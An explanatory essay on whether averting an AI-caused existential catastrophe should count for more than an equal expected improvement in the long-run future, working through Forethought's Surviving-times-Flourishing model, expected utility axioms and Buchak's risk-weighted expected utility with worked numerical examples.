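# Should averting an AI catastrophe count for more than an equal expected gain in how good the future is?

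## What is being compared when averted catastrophe is weighed against a better future?

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys nearly all the value the future could have held. Examples include human extinction and a takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value. Advanced AI might cause such a catastrophe. If humanity avoids one, AI might lead to a future that is mediocre, or to one far better than the present. People who want to improve the long-run future can therefore lower the chance of catastrophe or make the future better if no catastrophe happens.

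The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, put averting catastrophe ahead of improving the future in other ways. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule, claiming that many other actions can do as much for the long-run future. That dispute is mostly about how large the two kinds of gain are, and it leaves open whether equal gains of each kind should count equally.

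### Scale, prospects and expected value

The scale of a problem is how much value the world would gain by solving it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares cancer, which causes 8% of the world's ill health, with malaria, which causes 2.7%. Cancer is therefore the problem of greater scale. One can also measure scale by the value of solving a set share of a problem, say 10%, as long as the rest of the analysis uses the same share. Scale does not include how many people already work on a problem or how hard it is to solve.

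Nobody knows how the future will go, so the comparison has to be between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and its expected value is the average value of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1, and she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is worth 3/4. The end points are a convention. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 without changing her preferences.

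The holiday method assumes that a lottery is worth its expected value, so equal expected gains count equally on its scale by construction. People who reject equal weighting must either measure the goodness of outcomes another way or deny that a lottery is worth its expected value. 80,000 Hours makes the same assumption when it scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. It acknowledges that risk aversion could make the two differ in value, but treats the equivalence as a good approximation.

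### The value scale

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, sets out a scale for the value of the long-run future in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). The scale measures the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Extinction has the value 0 and the best feasible future has the value 1. The best feasible future is defined as one at the 99.99th centile of one's own probability distribution, which means that one gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance to anything better.

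A future worth 0.10 holds a tenth of the value of the best feasible one. Moving from 0 to 0.10 adds as much value as moving from 0.50 to 0.60. This is easy to forget because a future low on the scale could still look wonderful to anyone alive now. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* gives the example of Cockaigne, a land of plenty and eternal youth in medieval myth. Medieval peasants would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, even though these countries are far from perfect.

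The scale also runs below 0. A dystopia here means a lasting future worse than no future at all, such as one in which suffering heavily outweighs everything good. No convention sets the bottom of the scale, and the worst feasible future might lie at −0.1 or −10, depending on what is physically possible and how one weighs suffering.

### Surviving and Flourishing

Forethought approximates the expected value of the long-run future as Surviving times Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of roughly zero value, meaning within 0.1 percentage points of 0. Forethought uses a range because a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) is very unlikely to be worth exactly 0. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. The approximation works because futures without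 survival add almost nothing to the expected value. The model treats humanity's chances in later centuries as fixed. It also assumes that Flourishing is positive, because if it were negative, a higher chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse.

Forethought's illustrative figures are 0.80 for Surviving and 0.10 for Flourishing, which give an expected value of 0.080. One project might lower the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point while another makes surviving futures slightly better, with each leaving the other factor unchanged.

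| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Averting catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| Improving the future | 0.80 | 0.10125 | 0.081 |

Flourishing has to rise by only an eighth of a percentage point to match the expected gain from one extra percentage point of survival. This is because an improvement in quality adds value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, whereas the extra point of survival adds only a 1% chance of a future worth 0.10. From the same figures, Forethought concludes that poor futures are a problem 36 times the scale of near-term catastrophe. That estimate doesn't affect the comparison between the two projects, because their expected gains are equal by design.

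*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that splits the benefit of any action into these two kinds of gain. Let P₀ and K₀ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the expected value of the future without catastrophe, if one simply wastes one's time and money. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if one acts. Then:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second is its "trajectory impact". In the example, averting catastrophe has an existential impact of 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 and no trajectory impact. Improving the future has a trajectory impact of 0.80 × 0.00125 = 0.001 and no existential impact. Real actions will often have some of each, and the two can have opposite signs.

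The two projects produce the same average but different prospects. After one, the chance of a near-worthless future is 19%. After the other, it is still 20%, but the expected value of the future in the remaining 80% of cases is slightly higher. Flourishing is also an average. A value of 0.10 could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.10, or that there is a nine in ten chance of a future worth 0.01 and a one in ten chance of a future worth 0.91. A project could then raise Flourishing by improving every surviving future a little or by making the rare excellent ones a little more likely, and anyone who cares about more than the average needs to know which.

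### Relative weight

The relative weight of averted catastrophe is how many units of expected gain in future quality count the same as one unit of expected gain from averting catastrophe. At a relative weight of 1, the two projects in the table are equally good. To match a one-percentage-point increase in Surviving, Flourishing would have to rise to 0.1025 at a weight of 2 and to 0.1125 at a weight of 10. A weight below 1 favours improving the future.

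A hypothetical case from *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how the weight given to averting catastrophe can change a decision. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable from then on. Under Maxipok, the governments should form it. On equal weighting they should not, since they would give up 5% of the future's value to remove a 1% risk of losing it. Forming it would be better only if averting catastrophe counts for more than five times as much as an equal expected gain in the future's value.

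The weight given to averting catastrophe can vary with how likely catastrophe already is, how quality is distributed across the futures that avoid it, and whether a gain in quality improves the worst of those futures or the best.

### Four reasons for a weight other than 1

Good things may have diminishing value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a person who loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup, so she prefers one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. Someone could value happy lives similarly, counting the first trillion for more than the next trillion. Suppose the 0-to-1 scale measures total wellbeing, true value is the square root of that total, and every surviving future stands at 0.10. The extra percentage point of survival then adds about 0.0032 units of value, and the rise from 0.10 to 0.10125 adds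 about 0.0016, so the relative weight is roughly 2.

Such a person could also redraw the scale to measure value directly. A surviving future would then score about 0.32 instead of 0.10. Equal gains on the new scale would count equally, but the two projects would no longer produce equal gains. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what the numbers measure. If there is a limit to how good any outcome can be, the redrawn scale may put quite ordinary good futures close to 1.

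Caution can also come from the decision rule. The encyclopedia's second coffee drinker enjoys every cup as much as the last, but she also takes the sure cup, because she would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at something very valuable. Her preference reflects how she combines the possibilities, not how much she values coffee. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for this preference by letting worse outcomes count for more than their probabilities alone would warrant. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, someone who follows such a rule has a reason to give extra weight to reducing its probability, even if she thinks a future with twice the happiness is exactly twice as good.

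Suffering may count for more than happiness. This claim is about the worth of outcomes, so it would hold even without uncertainty. It lowers the value of every future that contains both suffering and happiness. If the effect is strong enough, even Flourishing has negative value, and averting extinction is no longer a gain. Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that views giving very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to support the conclusion that premature extinction would be bad. Caution about suffering can therefore lower the relative weight of averting extinction, whereas the coffee drinkers' kinds of caution would raise it in these simple cases.

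Lastly, some decision theorists would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea back to Nicolaus Bernoulli. It is appealing because it blocks fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can always beat a guaranteed modest good. The rule could count against either project. If the quality gain consists of a minute extra chance of a near-best future, the rule treats that gain as zero. It could do the same to one person's contribution to averting catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, one extra person working on a problem with a combined score of 24 lowers existential risk by 0.00001%, which a strict enough cut-off would also treat as zero.

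Someone can accept several of these reasons at once, and they need not agree.

### Catastrophes near zero and below zero

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes at quite different places on the value scale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth by mass surveillance for thousands of years, until the ash from a supervolcano ends agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage, they point out, came when the regime took hold. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, whether or not anyone dies out. (They also name its mirror image, the "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before; the origin of life may have been one.)

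A loss that large can leave the value of the world near 0 or well below it, and whether humans survive doesn't determine which. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a superintelligent AI that creates a future of near-zero value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. The entry *risks of astronomical suffering* on the online forum LessWrong gives further examples, which fall on the value scale roughly as follows.

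| | Near 0 | Below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out | Misaligned AI wipes out humanity | Misaligned AI wipes out humanity, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations |
| Humans remain | Misaligned AI keeps humans as "pets", without immense suffering | Misaligned AI fills the universe with severe suffering |

Even takeover by an AI that feels nothing could lead to better or worse futures. Greaves notes that it need not be a catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives.

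In the two-factor model, this split awkwardly classes preventing a dystopia as improving the future. A dystopia worth −0.40 is far from 0, so by Forethought's definition it counts as survival with lower Flourishing. Forethought encounters the same problem in its discussion of aliens. If worthless AI spread through space and displaced aliens who would have used the same resources well, the result would be far below 0 and would technically count as survival. Forethought avoids this by moving the zero point to the takeover itself, so that preventing a takeover still counts as work on Surviving.

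Suppose a project replaces that dystopia with an ordinary future worth 0.10, and that the dystopia would otherwise have occurred in one in 400 surviving futures. Flourishing rises by 0.5 ÷ 400, or 0.00125, the same gain as in the table. A person whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would now have more reason to favour the Flourishing project, because extinction is no longer the worst outcome.

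People who give priority to preventing suffering would agree with her about the dystopia, for reasons unrelated to risk. They may not object much to a universe of unfeeling machines, since no one in it suffers. Greaves similarly points out that people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. Someone whose worry is the loss of trillions of happy lives would instead see extinction and the unfeeling machines as about equally terrible, and would think that adding a small chance of a mild dystopia makes neither much worse.

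## Why might equal expected gains count equally?

The strongest argument for a relative weight of 1 comes from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between prospects satisfy four axioms, they rank those prospects by expected value on some scale. The axioms can also serve as claims about which prospects are better, regardless of what anyone prefers. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) applies them this way, which suits a question about how good the future is.

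### The four axioms

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: rankings carry over, so if prospect A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second.
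- Independence: if prospect A is at least as good as prospect B, then for any prospect C and any probability p, a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as a gamble that gives B with probability p and otherwise C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual defence of transitivity. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back, so she ends up where she started with less money. Completeness is more doubtful. Two more people learning to read is hard to compare with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and futures full of very different beings may be even harder to compare.

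Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Many people who say they wouldn't risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a tiny risk of death. Continuity likewise implies that a small enough risk of extinction is worth taking to turn a middling long-run future into the best feasible one.

The case for equal weighting depends mainly on independence. Suppose governments are choosing between two projects when astronomers find an asteroid that has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, whatever anyone does. The choice of project makes no difference if the asteroid hits and is the same as before if it misses, so under independence the asteroid can't change which project is better. For the same reason, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to a given future is worth the same whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 90%.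 Risk-averse decision theories reject independence, and many people's choices between gambles violate it.

### Measuring a future by gambles

Calculating expected value requires knowing how much better one future is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying an umbrella 5 and walking dry without one 10, she should take the umbrella, because its expected value is 5, against 4 for leaving it. If the same outcomes are worth 2, 4 and 8, she should leave it, by 4.4 to 4. Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order but space them differently, so we need to say what the spacing represents.

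Gambles let us measure how good a future is, as in the holiday example. By continuity, any future between extinction and the best feasible future in value is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. If the gamble has a probability p of the best feasible future and otherwise leads to extinction, the future is worth p. So a future worth 0.10 is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

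The method also works for futures worse than extinction, which have values below zero. If extinction is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability w and a dystopia otherwise, the dystopia is worth −w/(1 − w). For example, if w is 2/7, or about 29%, the dystopia is worth −0.40.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use bananas, strawberries and coconuts to explain why this scale leads to expected value, and the same steps work for futures. For example, a coin flip might lead to either a future worth 0.30 or one worth 0.10. Independence allows one to replace each future with the equally good gamble. The coin flip then becomes a two-stage gamble whose overall chance of the best feasible future is half of 0.30 plus half of 0.10, or 0.20. The coin flip is therefore worth 0.20, the average of its two outcomes' values.

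The two projects with equal expected gains can be reduced in the same way. Averting catastrophe gives an 81% chance of a future worth 0.10. Replacing that future with its equivalent gamble leaves an 8.1% chance of the best feasible future and a 91.9% chance of extinction. Improving the future gives an 80% chance of a future worth 0.10125, which reduces to the same 8.1% and 91.9% chances. Since both projects are equivalent to the same gamble, neither can be better.

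### Counting caution twice

If we measure the value of a future by the gambles a person would accept, that value already reflects any reluctance she has to gamble with survival. Suppose she thinks an ordinary surviving future would contain a tenth of the happiness of the best feasible one, but would give it up only for a gamble with at least a 30% chance of the best future and catastrophe otherwise. The ordinary future is then worth 0.30 to her, not 0.10, and an extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.003 instead of 0.001. Her caution has tripled the value of averting catastrophe. If she also gave averting catastrophe a relative weight of 3, she would be counting the same caution twice, and averting catastrophe would count nine times as much as it would based on happiness alone.

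The argument works only if the numbers are derived from preferences between gambles. The economist Franz Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, holds that utility measured this way combines how well off people are with their attitude to risks about how well off they will be. Someone who could measure the goodness of outcomes separately, say by adding up happiness, would have numbers that don't already include caution about risk, so she could add caution without counting it twice. The axioms guarantee that equal expected gains count equally on the scale derived from gambles, which need not match total happiness.

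The economist John Harsanyi used the same axioms to argue that there is less room for caution than this suggests. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ann and Bob both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut, which they like least. In a second arrangement, the coin decides who gets the good fruit and who gets the coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of the good fruit in both arrangements. If prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, the two arrangements are equally good, although only the first risks disappointing both people. Harsanyi built on this to conclude that the overall good is the sum of each person's utility. A loss would then get no extra weight for falling on everyone at once, as an existential catastrophe does.

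However, Ann and Bob exist in every outcome, while extinction prevents most future people from existing, so applying the result to extinction takes further assumptions. *Welfare vs. Utility* also criticises Harsanyi for assuming that society should be neutral about risks to welfare even when its members are not. With Dietrich's separate measure of welfare, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

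### What is a middling future worth?

If caution should be built into the estimates, the comparison depends heavily on the value we assign to an ordinary surviving future. *Better Futures*, William MacAskill's 2025 essay series from Forethought, puts the probability of survival (Surviving) above 0.80 and the expected value of a surviving future (Flourishing) below 0.10, where the best feasible future is worth 1. At exactly 0.80 and 0.10, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. This ratio varies enormously across the inputs that MacAskill and Forethought consider.

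| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from solving non-Surviving | Gain from solving non-Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The ratio equals the odds of Surviving divided by the "odds" of Flourishing. In the second row, that is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36. Non-Flourishing is the larger problem whenever Flourishing is lower than Surviving. Forethought prefers a ratio of around 100. It also makes a different comparison, in which a percentage point of Flourishing is worth 8 times as much as a percentage point of Surviving when Surviving is 0.80 and Flourishing is 0.10.

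MacAskill suggests that the expected ratio might be higher than one's median estimate, because extreme ratios pull up the average. But an average of ratios can mislead. If someone thinks the top and bottom rows are equally likely, and that the best feasible future is equally valuable in both, the average ratio is about 4,900. But the average gains are 0.65 from solving non-Flourishing and 0.088 from solving non-Surviving, so the first is only about 7.5 times the second.

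If Flourishing is measured by gambles, a value of 0.10 implies that humanity should give up certain survival, with the usual range of futures, for an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction. Anyone who finds that trade absurd should set Flourishing higher. MacAskill himself found a similar trade hard to accept in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett. The safe option in that trade was a common-sense utopia, meaning a free, rich and happy society on roughly the scale of our solar system.

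### How strong would an asymmetry have to be?

Solving non-Flourishing has 36 times the expected gain of solving non-Surviving, so solving non-Surviving needs a relative weight above 36 to reverse the ranking. At a weight of 10, it would count for 0.20, well below the 0.72 for solving non-Flourishing. A weight of 2 is enough to decide between two projects with equal expected gains, but it makes non-Surviving the larger problem only if the inputs are close to those in the top row of the table.

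Caution that is already in the numbers raises Flourishing instead, and the two problems are equal in size when Flourishing reaches 0.80, the same as Surviving. The person who values futures by the square root of their total wellbeing puts Flourishing at 0.32, which lowers the ratio from 36 to just under 9. To make the two problems about the same size, she would have to use something like the tenth root, which puts Flourishing at 0.79. She would then refuse to trade an ordinary future for a 75% chance of the best feasible one.

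Giving suffering extra weight can have the opposite effect. MacAskill tentatively thinks that bads such as suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. If surviving futures contain 0.12 of good and 0.02 of bad on average, weighting the bad by 4 lowers Flourishing from 0.10 to 0.04 and raises the ratio to 96. Weighting it by 10 makes Flourishing negative, so averting extinction becomes a loss and the test no longer applies.

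### Objections about tractability

In March 2025, five months before MacAskill published his estimates, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, held a debate on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. In its *Discussion Thread*, several people favoured preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could do much about the quality of the long-run future. One of them accepted equal weighting, agreeing that going from 0% to 1% of possible value is worth as much as going from 98% to 99%. That person's only objection to prioritising better futures was about tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring.

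Low tractability means that a given effort produces less value, which is a good reason to work on something else, but it doesn't change the scale of a problem or how much each unit of value counts. MacAskill considers it the strongest argument against his view, and the reason he isn't confident that Flourishing deserves higher priority. Companies and foundations can stockpile protective equipment or fund research on AI alignment by themselves, whereas rules on AI rights or the use of space usually need governments to agree. Some work on Flourishing might also take too long to matter before superintelligent AI arrives. But MacAskill recalls that working on AI takeover seemed nearly hopeless a decade ago, until researchers and new organisations made the problem tractable.

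Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, and that these differences roughly cancel. If Flourishing were 100 times less tractable and only 10 times more neglected, its advantage would fall from 36 times to 3.6 times.

In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the related worry that improvements to values and institutions might fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that events that lock in values or institutions are quite a bit more likely than extinction this century. Mogensen guessed that extinction is at least as likely as those events. If improvements fade, a project raises Flourishing by less than it first seems to, but solving the whole problem would be worth just as much.

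A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 discussion of the series with MacAskill's co-author Fin Moorhouse, asked why anyone should aim for near-best futures given the essays' pessimism about reaching them, and preferred to aim for very good futures that are easier to reach. Solving non-Flourishing outright may well be impossible, so the full gain of 0.72 is a poor estimate of what people can achieve. But even raising Flourishing from 0.10 to 0.125 would add as much value as eliminating all risk of near-term catastrophe.

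### Objections about scale

Other objections do change the ratio. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told the symposium that misaligned superintelligence was about 90% likely to wipe out the biosphere this century without a well-enforced global moratorium. If Surviving and Flourishing are both 0.10, solving either problem gains 0.09 and the ratio is 1. Moorhouse put the risk that intelligent life from Earth goes extinct at much less than 1%, but he counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life. His figure is compatible with a Surviving of 0.80, because AI takeovers that leave a nearly worthless future also lower Surviving.

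Scale also depends on whether the future is good at all. One participant in 2026 argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse answered that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider them very unlikely or unimportant. If Flourishing were close to zero, the ratio would be far larger than 36, because there would be almost nothing to gain from survival.

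Forethought also argues that averting catastrophe may be worth less than the simple model implies, because worlds that need saving are probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a Flourishing of 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a Flourishing of 0.01 and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they save is 0.019, rather than the 0.10 average across the two worlds. On these figures, solving non-Flourishing is worth about 185 times as much as solving non-Surviving. Forethought acknowledges that riskier worlds could instead have more valuable futures if they survive. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, they would make a sudden takeover more likely, but they would also let a surviving civilisation create more value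 with the same computing power.

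## Do risk-averse decision theories give extra weight to averting catastrophe?

Risk-averse decision theories reject independence, so they can count averting catastrophe for more than an equal expected gain in quality. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best developed of these theories. A fairly cautious version gives averting catastrophe a relative weight of about 2 in the running example, where Surviving is 0.80 and Flourishing is 0.10. That figure assumes all surviving futures are equally good. If some are far better than others, the weight can fall to 1 or lower.

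### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that most people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents them using a random number from 1 to 100, and Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, uses prizes of $1 million and $5 million. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

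| | Number is 1 | Number is 2–11 | Number is 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and A's prize is much larger. Most also prefer D to C, because D guarantees $1 million and C might leave them with nothing. But within each choice, both options pay the same amount on the numbers 12 to 100, and the two choices differ only in what that amount is. So Independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer C to D.

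The conflict arises whatever values one gives to the three amounts, so it remains even if extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. The economist Matthew Rabin found a related problem with explaining all caution by the diminishing value of money. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich she was. If the diminishing value of money were her only reason, she would also have to turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, and hardly anyone is that cautious. Buchak concludes that people also care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as the least it could pay.

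### How the theory scores a prospect

Risk-weighted expected utility takes three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Start with the value of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed.
3. For each step up the ranking, add the improvement in value multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

If the outcomes have values u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the i-th, then:

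score = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r expresses a person's attitude to risk. It must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability p rises. If r(p) = p, the score is just the expected value. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability, so the worse outcomes have more influence on the score. At the cautious extreme, r is 0 for every probability below 1, and only the worst outcome matters.

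In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) gives the example of someone who could leave a dull but stable job, worth 4, for a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. With r(p) = p², the start-up's score adds up as follows.

| Improvement | Probability of doing at least this well | Weight | Contribution |
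|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The total is 3.1001, so she should keep her job. The start-up's expected value is 4.01, so someone who maximized expected value would leave. A person who likes risk might use the square root of p instead, which gives the start-up a score of 4.88.

The same risk function allows the usual Allais choices of A over B and D over C. If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, A scores 0.02 and B 0.0121, while C scores 0.9901 and D scores 1. This is because an extra percentage point of probability counts for more the closer it is to certainty. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021 to the weight on winning, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199.

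### The weight on survival

Suppose first that every surviving future is worth 0.10. Then there are only two outcomes, catastrophe (worth 0) and survival (worth 0.10). With r(p) = p², the score is Surviving squared, multiplied by Flourishing.

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Score with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.0640 |
| Averting catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.0656 |
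| Improving the future | 0.80 | 0.10125 | 0.081 | 0.0648 |

Averting catastrophe adds 0.0016 to the score and improving the future adds 0.0008, so the relative weight is about 2. Each project raises its own factor by 1.25%, but the score uses the square of Surviving and not of Flourishing. For the same reason, a risk function of p³ would give a weight of about 3. With power functions like these, the relative weight for small changes doesn't depend on how likely catastrophe is.

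Risk aversion has a similar effect when we compare solving each problem completely. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the score from 0.064 to 0.10, a gain of 0.036. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it from 0.064 to 0.64, a gain of 0.576. The second gain is 16 times the first, compared with 36 times on expected value, so risk aversion more than halves the advantage of improving the future but still leaves it large.

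Only extreme risk aversion would make the two problems equal in size. The risk function would have to be about p^10.3, and someone that risk-averse about money would prefer 8 cents for certain to a coin flip between $100 and nothing (assuming each extra dollar is worth the same to her).

### Caution on behalf of other people

Buchak thinks that rational people can have quite different attitudes to risk, so her theory alone doesn't determine how much weight averting catastrophe should get relative to improving the future. But decisions about catastrophe affect many people besides those who make them, and she argues that we should be more cautious when choosing for others.

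Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either treatment for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance if you don't know which risks he would take. Under her Risk Principle, you should assume that a person has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless you know otherwise.

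She defends the principle by asking what we could say to the person afterwards. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor answer if heat has left him in intense pain. We could better justify using ice, even if it left him in moderate pain, by saying "heat might have made it much worse." She thinks people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification, but those who miss out on a benefit are still owed some, so we shouldn't look only at the worst outcome.

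Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies the principle to future generations, whose attitudes to risk we don't know. She compares two policies by their effects on future people. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise give an outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but lowers the value of the other outcome to 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, at −25 against −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, limiting emissions is much better, at about −248 against −764.

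That risk function is close to the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable caution, though she calls her numbers very speculative. It gives the worse half of outcomes nearly five times as much weight as the better half. If we use the same function for the long-run future, the relative weight of averting catastrophe rises to about 2.5, and the ratio between the two problems falls to about 12 to 1. So someone as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable would still see non-Flourishing as much the larger problem, if they accepted the starting values of 0.80 and 0.10.

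Buchak also explains why attitudes to risk matter so much for this kind of choice. Someone who can repeat a favourable coin flip hundreds of times is almost sure to come out ahead, so both cautious and bold people will usually agree to play. Humanity can't repeat the century in which it builds advanced AI and average the results, so cautious and bold people may disagree about which risks to take.

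The Risk Principle is more open to dispute than the formula. Buchak admits she doesn't know why people can complain about too much risk but not about too much caution, and Mogensen doubts that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations. In a conference abstract, Buchak (2026) describes several ways to specify a principle for taking risks for others and prefers one of them.

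### When the extra weight disappears

The relative weight of 2 depends on the assumption that survival guarantees a middling future. Suppose instead that a Flourishing of 0.10 means a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of one worth almost nothing. Averting catastrophe then raises the overall chance of the best future from 8% to 8.1%. Improving the future by making the best outcome more likely raises it by the same amount. The two projects produce the same prospect, so any theory that ranks prospects only by the value and probability of their outcomes must rank the projects equally.

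When we compare solving each problem completely, risk aversion now favours improving the future over ensuring survival. Guaranteed survival would raise the chance of the best future only from 8% to 10%, which adds 0.0036 to the score when r(p) = p². Making every surviving future the best one would raise that chance from 8% to 80%, which adds 0.6336. The second gain is 176 times the first, compared with 36 times under expected value.

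Between these extremes, the weight depends on which futures a project improves. The table uses r(p) = p² to compare a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival with a rise in Flourishing from 0.10 to 0.10125.

| Surviving futures | How Flourishing rises | Relative weight of averting catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All worth 0.10 | All improve slightly | 2.0 |
| Nine in ten worth 0.01, one in ten worth 0.91 | The excellent ones become more likely | 1.9 |
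| Nine in ten worth 0.01, one in ten worth 0.91 | All improve slightly | 0.4 |
| Nine in ten worth 0, one in ten worth 1 | The best ones become more likely | 1.0 |

The weight of 0.4 means that a cautious person would prefer improving the future over averting catastrophe. Most surviving futures in that row are hardly better than extinction, so survival alone adds very little value. A small improvement to all of them raises the value of outcomes near the bottom of the ranking, to which a cautious person gives the most weight.

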